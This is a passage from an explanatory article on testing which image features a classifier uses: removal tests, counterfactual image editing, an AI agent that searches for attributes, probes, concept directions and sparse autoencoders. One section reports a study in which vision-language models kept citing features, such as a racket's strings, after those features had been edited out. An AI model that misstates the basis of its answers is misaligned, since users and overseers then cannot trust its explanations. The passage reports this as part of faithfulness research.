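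Judging by the single removals, the eyes matter a good deal and the beak hardly at all. If the two parts worked independently, removing both would cost 3.0 + 0.5 = 3.5. It costs 7.0, twice as much. The extra 3.5 is the interaction between the parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{both}} - \Delta_{\text{eyes}} - \Delta_{\text{beak}} = 7.0 - 3.0 - 0.5 = 3.5$$

The network uses the beak as a backup cue. Removing the beak lowers the logit by only 0.5 while the eyes are visible, but from 5.0 to 1.0 once the eyes have been removed. The drop of 0.5 alone would therefore understate the beak's importance when a bird's eyes are hidden behind a leaf, because the beak then provides most of the evidence.

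One way to give each part a fair share is to average over both orders of removal. If the eyes go first, they cost 3.0 and the beak then costs 4.0. If the beak goes first, it costs 0.5 and the eyes then cost 6.5. The averages are

$$\text{eyes: } \frac{3.0 + 6.5}{2} = 4.75 \qquad \text{beak: } \frac{0.5 + 4.0}{2} = 2.25$$

and they add up to the full 7.0. This average is the Shapley value, the quantity that SHAP estimates. For all five parts of a FunnyBird, there are 120 possible orders of removal, but only 32 different images to run, one for each combination of parts. The average is still a summary, however. A beak that always contributed 2.25, with or without the eyes, would get the same value as this backup beak, so it is better to report the four logits as well.

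Backup cues can also mislead the single-deletion score. Suppose the beak and the wings provide the same evidence, so removing either one has no effect but removing both lowers the model's output by 6.0, while removing the tail always lowers it by 0.5. Single deletion ranks the tail first. The average effects are 3.0 for the beak, 3.0 for the wings and 0.5 for the tail, so a map that correctly showed these values would score poorly. Hesse and colleagues state that their test assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately, which real networks may not do. Some of the low scores on FunnyBirds could therefore come from this assumption, though nobody knows how many.

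The choice of output also matters in the worked example. If there is one rival species and its logit stays at 0, removing the eyes lowers the correct species' logit by 3.0 but its probability by less than one percentage point, from 99.97% to 99.33%. With both parts removed, the probability is still 73%, so the predicted species never changes, and a tester who looked only at the label would conclude that neither part mattered.

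### How much the choices matter: breast MRI

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how far the conclusions of removal tests depend on such choices. They used a transformer that sorts MRI scans of a single breast into three classes: no lesion, benign and malignant. On 116 test scans, they removed patches in the order given by each saliency method, 5% at a time, and computed the area under the deletion curve. They did this with four replacements:

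- **Black:** a value darker than anything in the test scans.
- **White:** a value brighter than anything in the test scans.
- **Darkest value:** the lowest value in the scan itself.
- **Attention masking:** no new colour at all. The transformer simply can't draw on the missing patches.

The table gives the results for a random order and three of the methods. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients, and gradient attention rollout combines attention weights and gradients across layers. Lower numbers are better because they mean that confidence fell faster.

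| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the maps did hardly any better than a random order, and HiResCAM did slightly worse. With attention masking, all three clearly beat the random order. The black patches probably disturbed the network so much that their position hardly mattered. A researcher who had tried only black patches might have dismissed every method as useless. The ranking of the two best methods also changed with the replacement, but their confidence intervals overlap, so that change could be due to chance.

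Grad-CAM had scored better than the methods based on attention alone largely because it computes a separate map for each class, whereas a map of attention weights alone is the same for every class. To compare the two kinds fairly, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the gradient-based maps over the three classes. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, while the two attention-only methods scored 0.407 and 0.413.

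Poolpol and colleagues name two other choices that can affect the results, though they didn't vary either. One is granularity, the size of the pieces. This can matter a lot. For example, Google PAIR's watermark showed up with a large box but not with a finer grid. The other is whether to measure confidence in the predicted class or the correct one. These classes differed on the 43% of test scans that the breast MRI network got wrong. If the network classifies a malignant tumour as benign, removing the region that caused the error should lower its confidence in "benign" but might raise its confidence in "malignant".

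This small study tested only one network, so the ranking of the methods may not hold elsewhere. The evidence for the effect of black patches is stronger because it agrees with the much larger ImageNet experiment by Hooker and colleagues. Anyone who reports a removal test should state what replaced the removed pieces, the size of the pieces and the class, and preferably show that the result holds for more than one replacement.

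### What a drop, or no drop, allows one to conclude

Covering a cat's eyes might lower the "cat" logit much more than covering equal patches of cheek and forehead does. If this holds over a few hundred photographs, and for a blur as well as a grey patch, the tester can say that this network's score depends on something in the eye region of photographs like these. A saliency map alone can't support that causal claim. The tester might also expect the network to do worse on sleeping cats, but closed lids are not the same as a grey patch, so photographs of sleeping cats would be a better test.

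The result wouldn't show that the network needs slit pupils, because the iris, the lids and everything else in the region disappeared with them. It also wouldn't show that the network ignores the ears. In the worked example, removing the eyes caused a large drop and removing the beak caused a tiny one, but the network used both.

If the score barely changes, the tester can conclude that the network doesn't need the eyes while the rest of the cat is visible. The eyes may still be one of several interchangeable cues, or the replacement may have left enough of them behind. The test may also have been too weak to detect an effect. For example, an average drop of 0.1 with a margin of error of 2.0 doesn't rule out a large effect.

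To support the stronger claim that the network doesn't use the eyes at all, the tester should first show that the test can detect such a feature, for instance on a network that has to rely on tinted eyes. The tester should then cover the eyes together with each likely substitute, such as the ears, the muzzle or both. If covering the eyes never hurts the prediction more than the controls do, whatever else is hidden, the network probably doesn't use them. For a FunnyBird, 32 images cover every combination of parts, but nobody has a complete list of parts for a real cat. A tester who covered the eyes, ears and muzzle in every combination could still miss that the network uses the eyes, if it switches to the texture of the fur when they are hidden.

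## Which property of the highlighted part does the model use?

Covering a cat's eyes removes the pupils, irises and lids together, so a lower score for "cat" doesn't show which of their properties mattered. To find out, a tester has to edit the photograph so that only one property changes. The edited photograph is called a counterfactual image.

Let $D(x) = S_{\text{cat}}(x) - S_{\text{dog}}(x)$ be the classifier's preference for "cat" over "dog". Suppose $D$ is 4.0 for a photograph of a cat with slit pupils and yellow irises, and falls to 0.5 when the eyes are covered. The tester makes three edited versions and keeps the dark area of the pupils the same in all of them, so that their shape changes but not their size. With invented numbers, $D$ might be:

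| | Yellow irises | Brown irises |
|---|---|---|
| Slit pupils | 4.0 (original) | 3.7 |
| Round pupils | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Rounding the pupils lowers $D$ by about 3 with either iris colour, while changing the colour lowers it by at most 0.3, so in this photograph the classifier relies far more on pupil shape than on iris colour. Covering the eyes could still lower $D$ from 4.0 to 0.5 if the two effects were swapped, so that result alone can't show which property the classifier uses. To test pupil size, the tester would compare narrow and wide pupils of the same shape.

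A person can make such edits by hand for a few photographs, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers on X-rays. But this is slow and only tests properties somebody has already thought of. Image generators can make the edits in bulk, and some methods also use them to search for properties to test.

### StylEx: a generator trained with the classifier

Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues introduced one such method, StylEx, in *Explaining in Style* (2021). They point out that a saliency map may show which areas to change to affect a prediction, but not how to change them.

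StylEx is based on StyleGAN2, a network that generates realistic images from a long list of numbers called style coordinates. Earlier research had found that a single coordinate often controls a single recognisable property. But an ordinary generator learns to imitate the overall look of its training photographs and may leave out small details that matter to a particular classifier, so Lang and colleagues included the classifier in the generator's training.

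An encoder network first turns a photograph $x$ into a short list of numbers. The classifier's output for $x$ is added to that list, a simple transformation turns the result into style coordinates, and the generator uses these to draw a new image $x'$ that should look like $x$. Training minimises the sum of four losses:

$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + L_{\text{reg}} + L_{\text{rec}} + L_{\text{cls}}$$

The first, $L_{\text{adv}}$, penalises images that a second network can distinguish from real photographs, and $L_{\text{reg}}$ is a standard term that keeps the generator well behaved. The reconstruction loss $L_{\text{rec}}$ penalises differences between $x'$ and $x$. The last term is specific to StylEx, and penalises a drawing that the classifier judges differently from the photograph:

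$$L_{\text{cls}} = \sum_k P_k(x') \log \frac{P_k(x')}{P_k(x)}$$

where $P_k$ is the classifier's probability for class $k$. If the classifier gives the photograph a 90% probability of being a cat and gives the drawing the same, this loss is 0. It is 0.04 if the probability for the drawing falls to 80%, and 0.31 if it falls to 60%. A generator that left out a detail the classifier depends on would therefore pay for it, even if the detail covered only a few pixels.

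### How AttFind chooses the properties

Most style coordinates have little to do with the classifier's decision. A search procedure called AttFind looks for those that do. To find the properties that make the classifier answer "dog", it works as follows:

1. Collect photographs that the classifier does not call dogs.
2. For each photograph, raise one style coordinate, generate the image and record the change in the "dog" logit. Then lower the same coordinate instead. Repeat this for every coordinate.
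3. Average the changes over the photographs, separately for each coordinate $s$ and direction $d$:

$$\bar{\Delta}[s,d] = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\big[S_{\text{dog}}(\tilde{x}_{s,d}) - S_{\text{dog}}(x)\big]$$

Here $X$ is the set of photographs and $\tilde{x}_{s,d}$ is the edited image.

4. Discard any coordinate that raises the logit in both directions, because its effect is inconsistent.
5. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average.
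6. Remove the photographs for which this change alone raised the logit by more than a chosen threshold, and go back to step 3 with the rest. Stop when no photographs are left or when there are enough coordinates.

Step 6 makes the list more varied. After the first coordinate accounts for some of the cats, AttFind picks the next coordinate for its effect on the remaining cats, so it doesn't keep choosing properties that matter only for the same photographs.

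The list describes the classifier's behaviour over many photographs. For a single photograph, Lang and colleagues either rank the coordinates by their effect on that image or add changes to them one at a time, always choosing the most effective next one, until the prediction flips.

### Eyes, ears and mouths

Lang and colleagues applied StylEx to a cat-and-dog classifier that was at least 95% accurate on photographs of animal faces. The properties that most affected the classifier's score included the shape of the eyes, whether the mouth was open or closed, and whether the ears were pointed or dropped. A viewer who expected the classifier to use the ears would therefore have been partly right.

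However, no small set of properties determined the classifiers' predictions. The researchers changed up to ten properties in each of 1,000 random images per classifier and counted how often the prediction flipped. The table compares StylEx with a version whose generator was trained without the classifier.

| Classifier | Generator trained without the classifier | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
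| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Diabetic swelling of the retina | 0.0% | 100% |

Flipping the classifier's decision on 94% of the cat and dog images took 40 properties. Lang and colleagues attribute this to the large visual differences between cats and dogs. The result also suggests that their classifier relied on many properties, unlike the home-made one that was "basically only looking at eyes".

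To check whether people could recognise the properties, the researchers showed users two animations of the same change and asked which of two further animations also showed it. Users were right 93% of the time for the top six cat-and-dog properties, compared with 65% for coordinates chosen by an earlier method and 50% expected from guessing. Other users described each change in one to four words. For the face and cat-and-dog classifiers, the descriptions of each coordinate's change all had a word in common, with one exception.

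This shows that people can see and name the changes, but a name can be too broad. "Eye shape" could mean the outline of the lids or the shape of the pupil. Lang and colleagues give a made-up example of an explanation in which larger pupils would lower the probability of "cat" by 10%. They don't report this as a finding, so StylEx doesn't confirm the slit-pupil explanation.

They also warn that an edit can change the classifier's output without changing the correct label. A closed mouth may move an image towards "cat" because of which photographs someone collected, even though dogs close their mouths too. The same caution applies in medicine. The review *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)* notes that a later application of StylEx to eye photographs and chest X-rays was not designed to infer causality.

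### Editing with diffusion models

StylEx needs a new generator for every classifier, and it works best on images of a single thing, such as a face or a leaf. Most newer methods use diffusion models, which learn to make realistic images by gradually removing noise. To edit a photograph, these methods add some noise and then remove it, while the classifier's gradient pushes the image towards another class.

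The classifier was trained on clean images, which makes it hard to use on a noisy, half-finished edit. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how successive methods have dealt with this. DiME, the first, removed all the noise at every step so that the classifier could judge a clean image, but this was slow. FastDiME used a quick but less accurate estimate of the clean image. *MaskDiME* (2026) added masks based on the classifier's gradients to confine the edit to the relevant area.

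FiRe keeps the noise at one level and uses a network that predicts the clean image in a single step. After each update, it combines the prediction $\hat{X}$ with the original photograph $X_0$:

$$X_{\text{new}} = M \odot \hat{X} + (1 - M) \odot X_0$$

The mask $M$ is 1 where the edit may show and 0 elsewhere, with a soft border, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Pixels outside the mask don't change. Editing stops once the target class is probable enough, which avoids unnecessary changes. FiRe made 1,000 edits of faces in 6.4 minutes, about three times as fast as MaskDiME.

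But FiRe builds its mask from a gradient map, so it can repeat that map's mistakes. If the eye signal is saturated, its gradient is zero, and the mask may never include the eyes. FiRe also keeps only the largest connected area of the map at each step. A cat's two eyes would often form separate areas, so the visible edit might change only one of them.

These methods look for any realistic change that flips the prediction, so someone still has to work out which property changed. Other methods start with a chosen property. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) let the user switch named concepts on and off while the model generates the image. In *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, Bender and Morik (2026) represent each image as a combination of separate components, reverse one and regenerate the image.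 Their method is fast because it needs no gradients, and it made about 12 edited faces per second, while DiME made about one every 100 seconds.

A user can also ask for an edit in words. *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) describes DiffEx, which uses a vision-language model to list properties that might matter, such as "beak shape", and a text-guided editor to apply each one to a set of photographs. It then ranks the properties by how much each edit changes the classifier's score. For a cat-and-dog classifier, the top ten included nose colour, whiskers, eye colour, an open or closed mouth, pointed ears and a collar. Adding a collar made the classifier much more likely to label the animal a dog, possibly because collars were more common on dogs than on cats in the training photographs.

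The photographs came from the same collection that Lang and colleagues had used, but the eye property was colour instead of shape. Both results may be right, because the two classifiers had different designs. It is also possible that each method found the eye property that its generator could most easily change.

For a classifier of bird species, the average change in score was 0.55 for head colour, 0.38 for beak shape, 0.37 for beak colour and 0.28 for eye colour. These figures don't show that the classifier relied more on beaks than on eyes, because nobody can say whether a new beak shape is as big a change as a new eye colour.

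Kazimi and colleagues also asked 35 people to identify which of four properties of a bird had been edited. Participants were right 53% of the time with a Grad-CAM map of the edited image, 76.5% with a StylEx edit and 88.4% with DiffEx. In one example, the edit changed the beak's shape, but the map highlighted the wing as well as the beak. The study illustrates the limits of maps, but the comparison gave DiffEx an advantage because its users also saw the name of the property.

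### Testing the evidence that a model names

Vision-language models can name the feature they say they used, and editing the image can test that claim. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, asked models to answer questions about images and explain their answers, then edited the features the models cited. In one example, a model identified a racket by its strings. After the researchers replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still cited the strings.

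A model may be right to keep its answer after an edit, because other evidence in the image may be enough. Ding and colleagues therefore counted a response as consistent if the edited image still supported the answer and the explanation no longer cited anything the edit had removed. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, scored highest of the six models, at 0.60 out of 1. The others scored between 0.44 and 0.57.

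A failure is evidence that the explanation doesn't match what the model detects. Passing the test is weaker evidence that they match, since the model may describe the edited image correctly and still base its answer on something else.

### When several properties change at once

An editor that turns slit pupils into round ones may also make the eyes larger or the fur browner, so the change in the score can't be attributed to the pupils. In Bender and Morik's example of a blond-hair classifier, older methods could change the hair and eyebrows together. Text instructions don't solve the problem. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) says that such instructions are often too imprecise for counterfactual reasoning. Kazimi and colleagues acknowledge that some of their edits changed more than they should have. Fifty people rated how well the edits left everything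 else unchanged, and the average was 3.2 out of 5 for both birds and faces.

This is difficult partly because properties occur together in real photographs. The method of Oueslati and colleagues preserves these correlations, which helps keep the images realistic. But if most of the cats with slit pupils also had pointed ears, an editor that preserved the correlation might change the ears along with the pupils.

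Ding and colleagues check automatically whether an edit stayed where it should. A program outlines the target object, enlarges the outline slightly to get a region $M$, and aligns the two images. It then computes the share of pixels that changed inside the region and outside it:

$$r_{\text{in}} = \frac{\text{changed pixels in } M}{\text{all pixels in } M}, \qquad r_{\text{out}} = \frac{\text{changed pixels outside } M}{\text{all pixels outside } M}$$

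An edit passes if $r_{\text{in}}$ is above 10% and $r_{\text{out}}$ is below 30%. On 128 edits, the results of this check matched one human judge's decisions about 90% of the time and another's 95% of the time. The two judges agreed with each other 87% of the time.

Those limits are too loose for a cat's eyes. If the eyes cover 2% of the image, an edit that also changed an area of background almost 15 times as large could still pass. A stricter limit on $r_{\text{out}}$ would help, but no such check can separate two properties in the same place, such as pupil shape and iris colour. To separate them, the tester has to measure both in the edited image, or use the four-image comparison and confirm that each edit changed only the property it was meant to change.

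### When the generator cannot draw the detail

If a generator can't draw slit pupils properly, editing them will have little effect, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores them. This happened with retinal images when Lang and colleagues trained the generator without the classifier. The classifier labeled every generated image healthy, so no edit flipped its prediction. When they included the classifier in training, edits to ten properties were enough to flip the prediction for every image.

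The simplest check is to pass a photograph through the generator without editing it. If $D$ is 4.0 for the photograph and 1.5 for the generator's copy, the generator has lost something the classifier uses. The tester should fix the generator before trusting any edit, or at least compare each edited image with the unedited copy instead of the photograph.

People should also confirm that the intended change is visible, which may require experts. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* reports such a study of diffusion edits of retinal images. Experts found clinically meaningful signs of disease in the generated retinal photographs and couldn't distinguish them from real ones. But they did better than chance at spotting generated OCT scans, which show the retina in cross-section. A realistic picture can still lack the detail the classifier uses, so it is best to do both checks.

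### When the change is an adversarial perturbation

A search that follows the classifier's gradient may flip the prediction through an adversarial change that people can't see. The visible part of the edit, such as a slightly rounder pupil, may then have had no effect on the prediction.

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, measured how often this happens. They added a copyright tag to photographs of faces so that the tag correlated with smiling, and trained a ResNet-18 to recognise smiles. They then used four diffusion methods to edit the photographs to flip the network's answer. To detect adversarial changes, they tested the successful edits on a second network, which they had trained to imitate the first, starting from different random weights. Crawford and colleagues tested adversarial examples in much the same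 way.

| Method | Edits that flipped the classifier | Share of those that also flipped the copy |
|---|---|---|
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% |
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100% |

DiME looks almost as good as SCE, the researchers' own method, when judged only by the classifier's answer. But only about one in eight of its successful edits also worked on the copy, compared with 91% on the same task without the tag. A method that works well on one classifier can therefore fail on another.

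SCE does better partly because it follows the gradients of a smoother imitation of the classifier, which has fewer quirks to exploit. This may also give it an advantage in the test, since edits found on one imitation are then tested on another. But SCE also did best on a separate measure. When a simulated user who knew about the tag used the edits to correct the training data, the classifier's errors fell by 70% with SCE, 38% with ACE, 8% with FastDiME and 3% with DiME. Still, SCE isn't always reliable, since only 64% of its successful edits also flipped the copy's prediction when the classifier was a vision transformer.

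Faster methods can succeed less often. Bender and Morik used a similar test on a classifier for blond hair, and counted an edit as successful only if it changed both networks' predictions. Their fast method succeeded for 42% of the photographs, compared with 92% for SCE, which was about 600 times slower.

*DocVCE* (2025) describes two ways to reduce the problem during the search. One uses the gradients of a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial changes, to restrict the gradients of the first. The other filters out adversarial gradients by looking for a consensus.

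A genuine edit could fail when tested on a copy, because the copy may not have learned everything the classifier uses. An invisible pattern could also pass, because some adversarial changes alter real features of the data. The tester can guard against these errors by making the same change by hand, or with an editor that has no access to the classifier's gradients. If rounding the pupils in a photo editor lowers $D$ as much as the generated edit, an adversarial pattern is an unlikely explanation.

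### Letting an agent search for the property

In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) used an AI agent called SAIA to decide which properties to test and interpret the results. SAIA runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that can also read images. It writes short programs that generate images, edit them and record the scores of the model under study.

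SAIA starts with a target, such as "vase", and looks at real images that get high scores. It proposes properties that might explain the scores, such as the presence of flowers, and tests them by making images that differ in those properties. Once it settles on an explanation, a separate copy of the language model describes 10 vases that should score high if the explanation is right and 10 that should score low. An image generator draws them, and the model under study scores the images. If the two groups' scores are too close, SAIA looks for what the images with unexpected scores have in common and starts another round. In one case, it first concluded that a teddy-bear detector gave higher scores in educational settings, then revised the explanation after finding that the high scores went with children playing with the bear.

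Li and colleagues allowed up to ten rounds, but most runs ended after two to four. Ten rounds cost about $3. SAIA's predecessor, MAIA, also proposes and tests properties, but stops at its first conclusion without checking whether that conclusion predicts the scores of new images.

To measure how well the agent works, the researchers built 130 models, each designed to rely on a known feature. These features fall into 18 categories, such as the object's colour, its material, its setting, and the age or sex of the person with it. Each model combines two existing networks. One detects an object, such as a bird, and the other checks for a condition, such as a beach. If the condition is missing, the model lowers the object's score.

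SAIA's explanations predicted these models' scores better than MAIA's did, and on average they improved with further rounds. They also did better than the best of ten independent MAIA runs, so the advantage didn't come just from making more attempts. But the gain in accuracy was moderate. In one set of comparisons, a language model judging which of two explanations was closer to the truth chose SAIA's over those of the other methods only about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

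### What the agent found in CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two widely used models, CLIP and a version of YOLOv8 trained to detect objects for self-driving cars. To check the findings, they collected real photographs with and without each property. The table gives the average scores.

| Model and target | Property | Generated images, with / without | Real photographs, with / without |
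|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |
| YOLOv8, cyclist | Seen from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |

The two models' scores are on different scales, so only comparisons within a row make sense. All the differences are in the predicted direction, but for teachers the gap is less than half as large in real photographs. For a property that SAIA proposed for wine glasses, the gap shrank from 0.06 to 0.01.

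The gap for pedestrians doubled instead. A detector that misses people away from crosswalks would be dangerous in a car. But real photographs with and without a crosswalk also differ in other ways. For instance, people on a crosswalk may be closer to the camera or less hidden by parked cars. To show that the crosswalk itself matters, someone would have to remove it from the photographs and leave the people unchanged.

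### Two properties, and the agent's own expectations

SAIA has more trouble when a model uses two properties. Li and colleagues built five models that needed both, such as a bench detector that responded fully only to wooden benches on a beach, and five for which either was enough. SAIA found both properties in four of the first five models but in only one of the second five. MAIA never found both. With so few models, the exact rates mean little, but a difference in this direction is expected, because when either of two cues is enough, such as eyes or ears, one can hide the other's effect.

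The researchers suggest that SAIA stops searching once it has found one property. That can't be the whole explanation, because it found neither property in three of the five models. For the bench detector, it reported a preference for traditional park benches, which are often wooden, in natural settings.

The image generator can also mislead the agent. In one experiment, the researchers replaced half of SAIA's image descriptions with blanks, so that the generator drew unrelated pictures. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of these trials. In another experiment, they biased the generator towards drawing men or women while SAIA studied a tie detector that relied on the wearer being a man. SAIA found the right answer every time, but needed more rounds when the generator mostly drew men, presumably because it had few images of women for comparison.

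Li and colleagues caution that the expectations built into the language model behind SAIA can limit the properties it considers and lead to confirmation bias. They tested models with unusual biases, such as an apron detector that responded more strongly to men. SAIA's explanations predicted these models' scores less accurately than the scores of models with familiar stereotypes, though the explanations still improved with more rounds. SAIA's instructions may add to the problem because they suggest kinds of bias to look for and give examples, such as higher scores for surfboards on beaches.

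None of the 130 models relied on a detail as small as a pupil, so it is unknown whether SAIA would find one. A tester could check this by running SAIA on a classifier that has to rely on tinted eyes, like the one in the dry run described earlier. For the original cat-and-dog classifier, the tester could give the agent a fixed list of properties, including pupil shape, pupil size, iris colour and ear shape, and require a result for each, even if the agent thinks the classifier is unlikely to use it.

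## Can the feature be found and switched off inside the network?

Editing a cat's pupils in a photograph can show that their shape matters to a classifier, but not which part of the network carries the information. To find that part, a tester changes the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute from the image, instead of the photograph. For example, the tester might find a unit that responds to eyes, set its output to zero and see whether the "cat" logit falls. This doesn't require an image generator, and the tester can apply the same change to every photograph. The main difficulty is knowing what the unit represents.

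### Present, readable and used

A network can contain information about eyes without using it. The information is present if the activations differ between cats with open eyes and cats with closed eyes. It is readable if a probe can recover it. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations, usually a linear one that computes

$$p = w \cdot h + b$$

where $h$ is the list of activations in one layer and $w$ and $b$ are learned. It answers "open" if $p$ is positive. The network uses the information only if its prediction depends on it.

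A network can contain information that a linear probe cannot fully recover. Suppose two units each have a value of +1 or −1, and the eyes are open exactly when the two values match. Together, the units determine whether the eyes are open, but a linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, while a probe with a hidden layer can classify all four.

A probe can also read information that the network doesn't use. If another unit is active for yellow irises but every later layer gives it a weight of zero, a probe can read the iris colour perfectly from that unit, even though the unit never affects the prediction. Probes can even succeed on networks that have learned nothing, like the untrained language model whose activity partly predicted whether film reviews were positive. So a successful probe is a reason to try an intervention, but it can't replace one.

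### Matching units to concepts

Network Dissection, which David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives names to individual units. It needs a collection of images in which people have outlined every instance of many concepts, including objects, parts, materials and textures. It then works as follows:

1. Run all the images through the network and record where each unit is active.
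2. For each unit, choose a threshold that its activation exceeds at only a small share of positions, such as 0.5%.
3. Enlarge the unit's activation maps to the size of the images and mark the area $M$ above the threshold.
4. Compare $M$ with the area $L$ that people outlined for each concept, over the whole collection:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

5. Name the unit after the concept with the highest score, if that score is high enough.

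If a unit marks 100 pixels, the outlined eyes cover 60 and the two areas share 40, the score is 40/120, or 0.33. The original threshold for naming a unit was only 0.04. Two areas of equal size reach that score when less than 8% of each overlaps, so a unit named "eye" might be active mostly on other things.

In a 2020 study, Bau and colleagues tested whether named units matter by switching them off in a network that recognised types of scene. They ranked the 512 units of one layer by how much removing each one harmed the recognition of ski resorts. The top four included detectors for snow and mountain tops. Without those four, accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes fell from about 81% to 64%, and without the top 20 it fell to about 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy over all types of scene hardly changed. This shows that the network used those units to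 recognise ski resorts, even if the names given to them are wrong.

### Concept directions

A concept may correspond to a combination of units instead of a single one. Such a combination is a direction in the space of activations. TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, measures how sensitive a class's logit is to a direction that the tester chooses by supplying examples. To test the eyes, the tester would:

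1. Collect images of cats' eyes and a set of random images.
2. Record the activations of one layer for both sets.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the eyes, is the concept direction $v$.
4. For each photograph $x$ of a cat, compute how fast the "cat" logit would change if the activations moved slightly along $v$:

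$$s(x) = \nabla_h S_{\text{cat}}(h(x)) \cdot v$$

5. Calculate the share of the $N$ cat photographs for which this sensitivity is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of photographs with } s(x) > 0}{N}$$

6. Repeat the procedure with directions learned from pairs of random sets, and check that the score for eyes differs from theirs.

The concept direction comes from a probe, so on its own it shows only that the network's activations separate eyes from random images. The sensitivity adds evidence about whether the network uses that information, but the score counts only how many sensitivities are positive, so 83 tiny positive sensitivities out of 100 give the same score of 0.83 as 83 large ones. The sensitivity is also a gradient, so it is zero for the saturated eye signal described earlier, even though removing the eyes would change the prediction.

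To test more directly whether the model uses the feature, the tester can remove the direction $v$ from the activations $h$. If $v$ has length 1, the activations without it are $h - (h \cdot v)\,v$. But if the eye images also contained more fur than the random ones, $v$ will partly represent fur, and removing $v$ will also remove some of the information about fur.

TCAV and Network Dissection also share a limitation that Sharma (2026) points out in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*. People have to supply the concepts in advance, and they may not think of the cue the network uses.

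### Why one unit may carry several features

Methods that find features without a list of concepts usually start from the idea of superposition, which holds that networks represent more features than they have units. Suppose two units have to represent three features:

| Feature in the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flower | 1 | 0 |
| Cat's eyes | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Headlights | −0.5 | −0.87 |

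A later layer can recover the eyes by computing $-0.5 \times \text{unit 1} + 0.87 \times \text{unit 2}$ and setting negative results to zero. This gives 1 for the eyes and 0 for each of the other two features. It works well as long as the features rarely occur together. If eyes and headlights appear in the same image, the result for the eyes falls to 0.5.

If a tester decides that unit 2 is the eye unit and switches it off, eyes and headlights produce the same activations, so later layers cannot distinguish them. This damages both features, so a change in the prediction could come from either. Researchers call a unit that responds to unrelated things polysemantic.

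A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It re-expresses the activations $x$ as a much longer list of features $z$, most of which are zero for any one input, and then reconstructs the activations from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Sharma trained one on a ConvNeXt that sorted photographs of aircraft into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy. The network's last feature stage divides each photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 768 numbers at each, and the autoencoder turned each set of 768 numbers into 8,192 features. Training minimised

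$$L = \mathrm{MSE}(\hat{x}, x) + 0.01 \times \mathrm{mean}(|z|)$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises active features. The reconstruction accounted for 99.8% of the variation in the activations.

To interpret a feature, Sharma looked at the 50 image patches that activated it most. One feature responded mainly to the rear landing gear of Boeing 737s and sometimes to their engines. Another responded mainly to the cockpits of old warplanes, with 78% of its top patches coming from a single aircraft family. Names based on these patches, such as "cockpit feature", are therefore approximate. That feature might represent the aircraft family instead of cockpits in general.

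### How to suppress a feature

Each feature $i$ adds its activation $z_i$ times a fixed list of numbers $d_i$ (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) to the reconstruction. Suppressing the feature removes that contribution:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{without } i} = \hat{x} - z_i d_i$$

The rest of the classifier then runs on the changed activations. Sharma did this for eight features, either at the one position where the feature was most active or at all 49. The network averages over the positions before it classifies the image, so a change at one position is divided by 49 in the average. An eye feature that is active at several positions could therefore seem unimportant if the tester suppressed it at only one.

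Sharma's design includes two controls that any such test needs. One suppresses a random feature instead of the one being tested. The other passes the activations through the autoencoder without suppressing anything, because an imperfect reconstruction can change the prediction by itself. If the "cat" logit falls from 8.0 to 7.4 after reconstruction alone and to 5.0 with the eye feature also suppressed, suppressing that feature accounts for 2.4 of the total drop of 3.0.

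Sharma also blurred the patch of the image where each feature was most active, and compared the effect with blurring a random patch. Agreement between the two tests would link the internal feature to something visible. The autoencoder revealed some recognisable features relevant to the class, but some features combined several patterns, and the evidence for a prediction was often spread over several regions and features. Suppressing one feature may therefore remove only part of what a person would call "the landing gear".

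### Circuits in vision transformers

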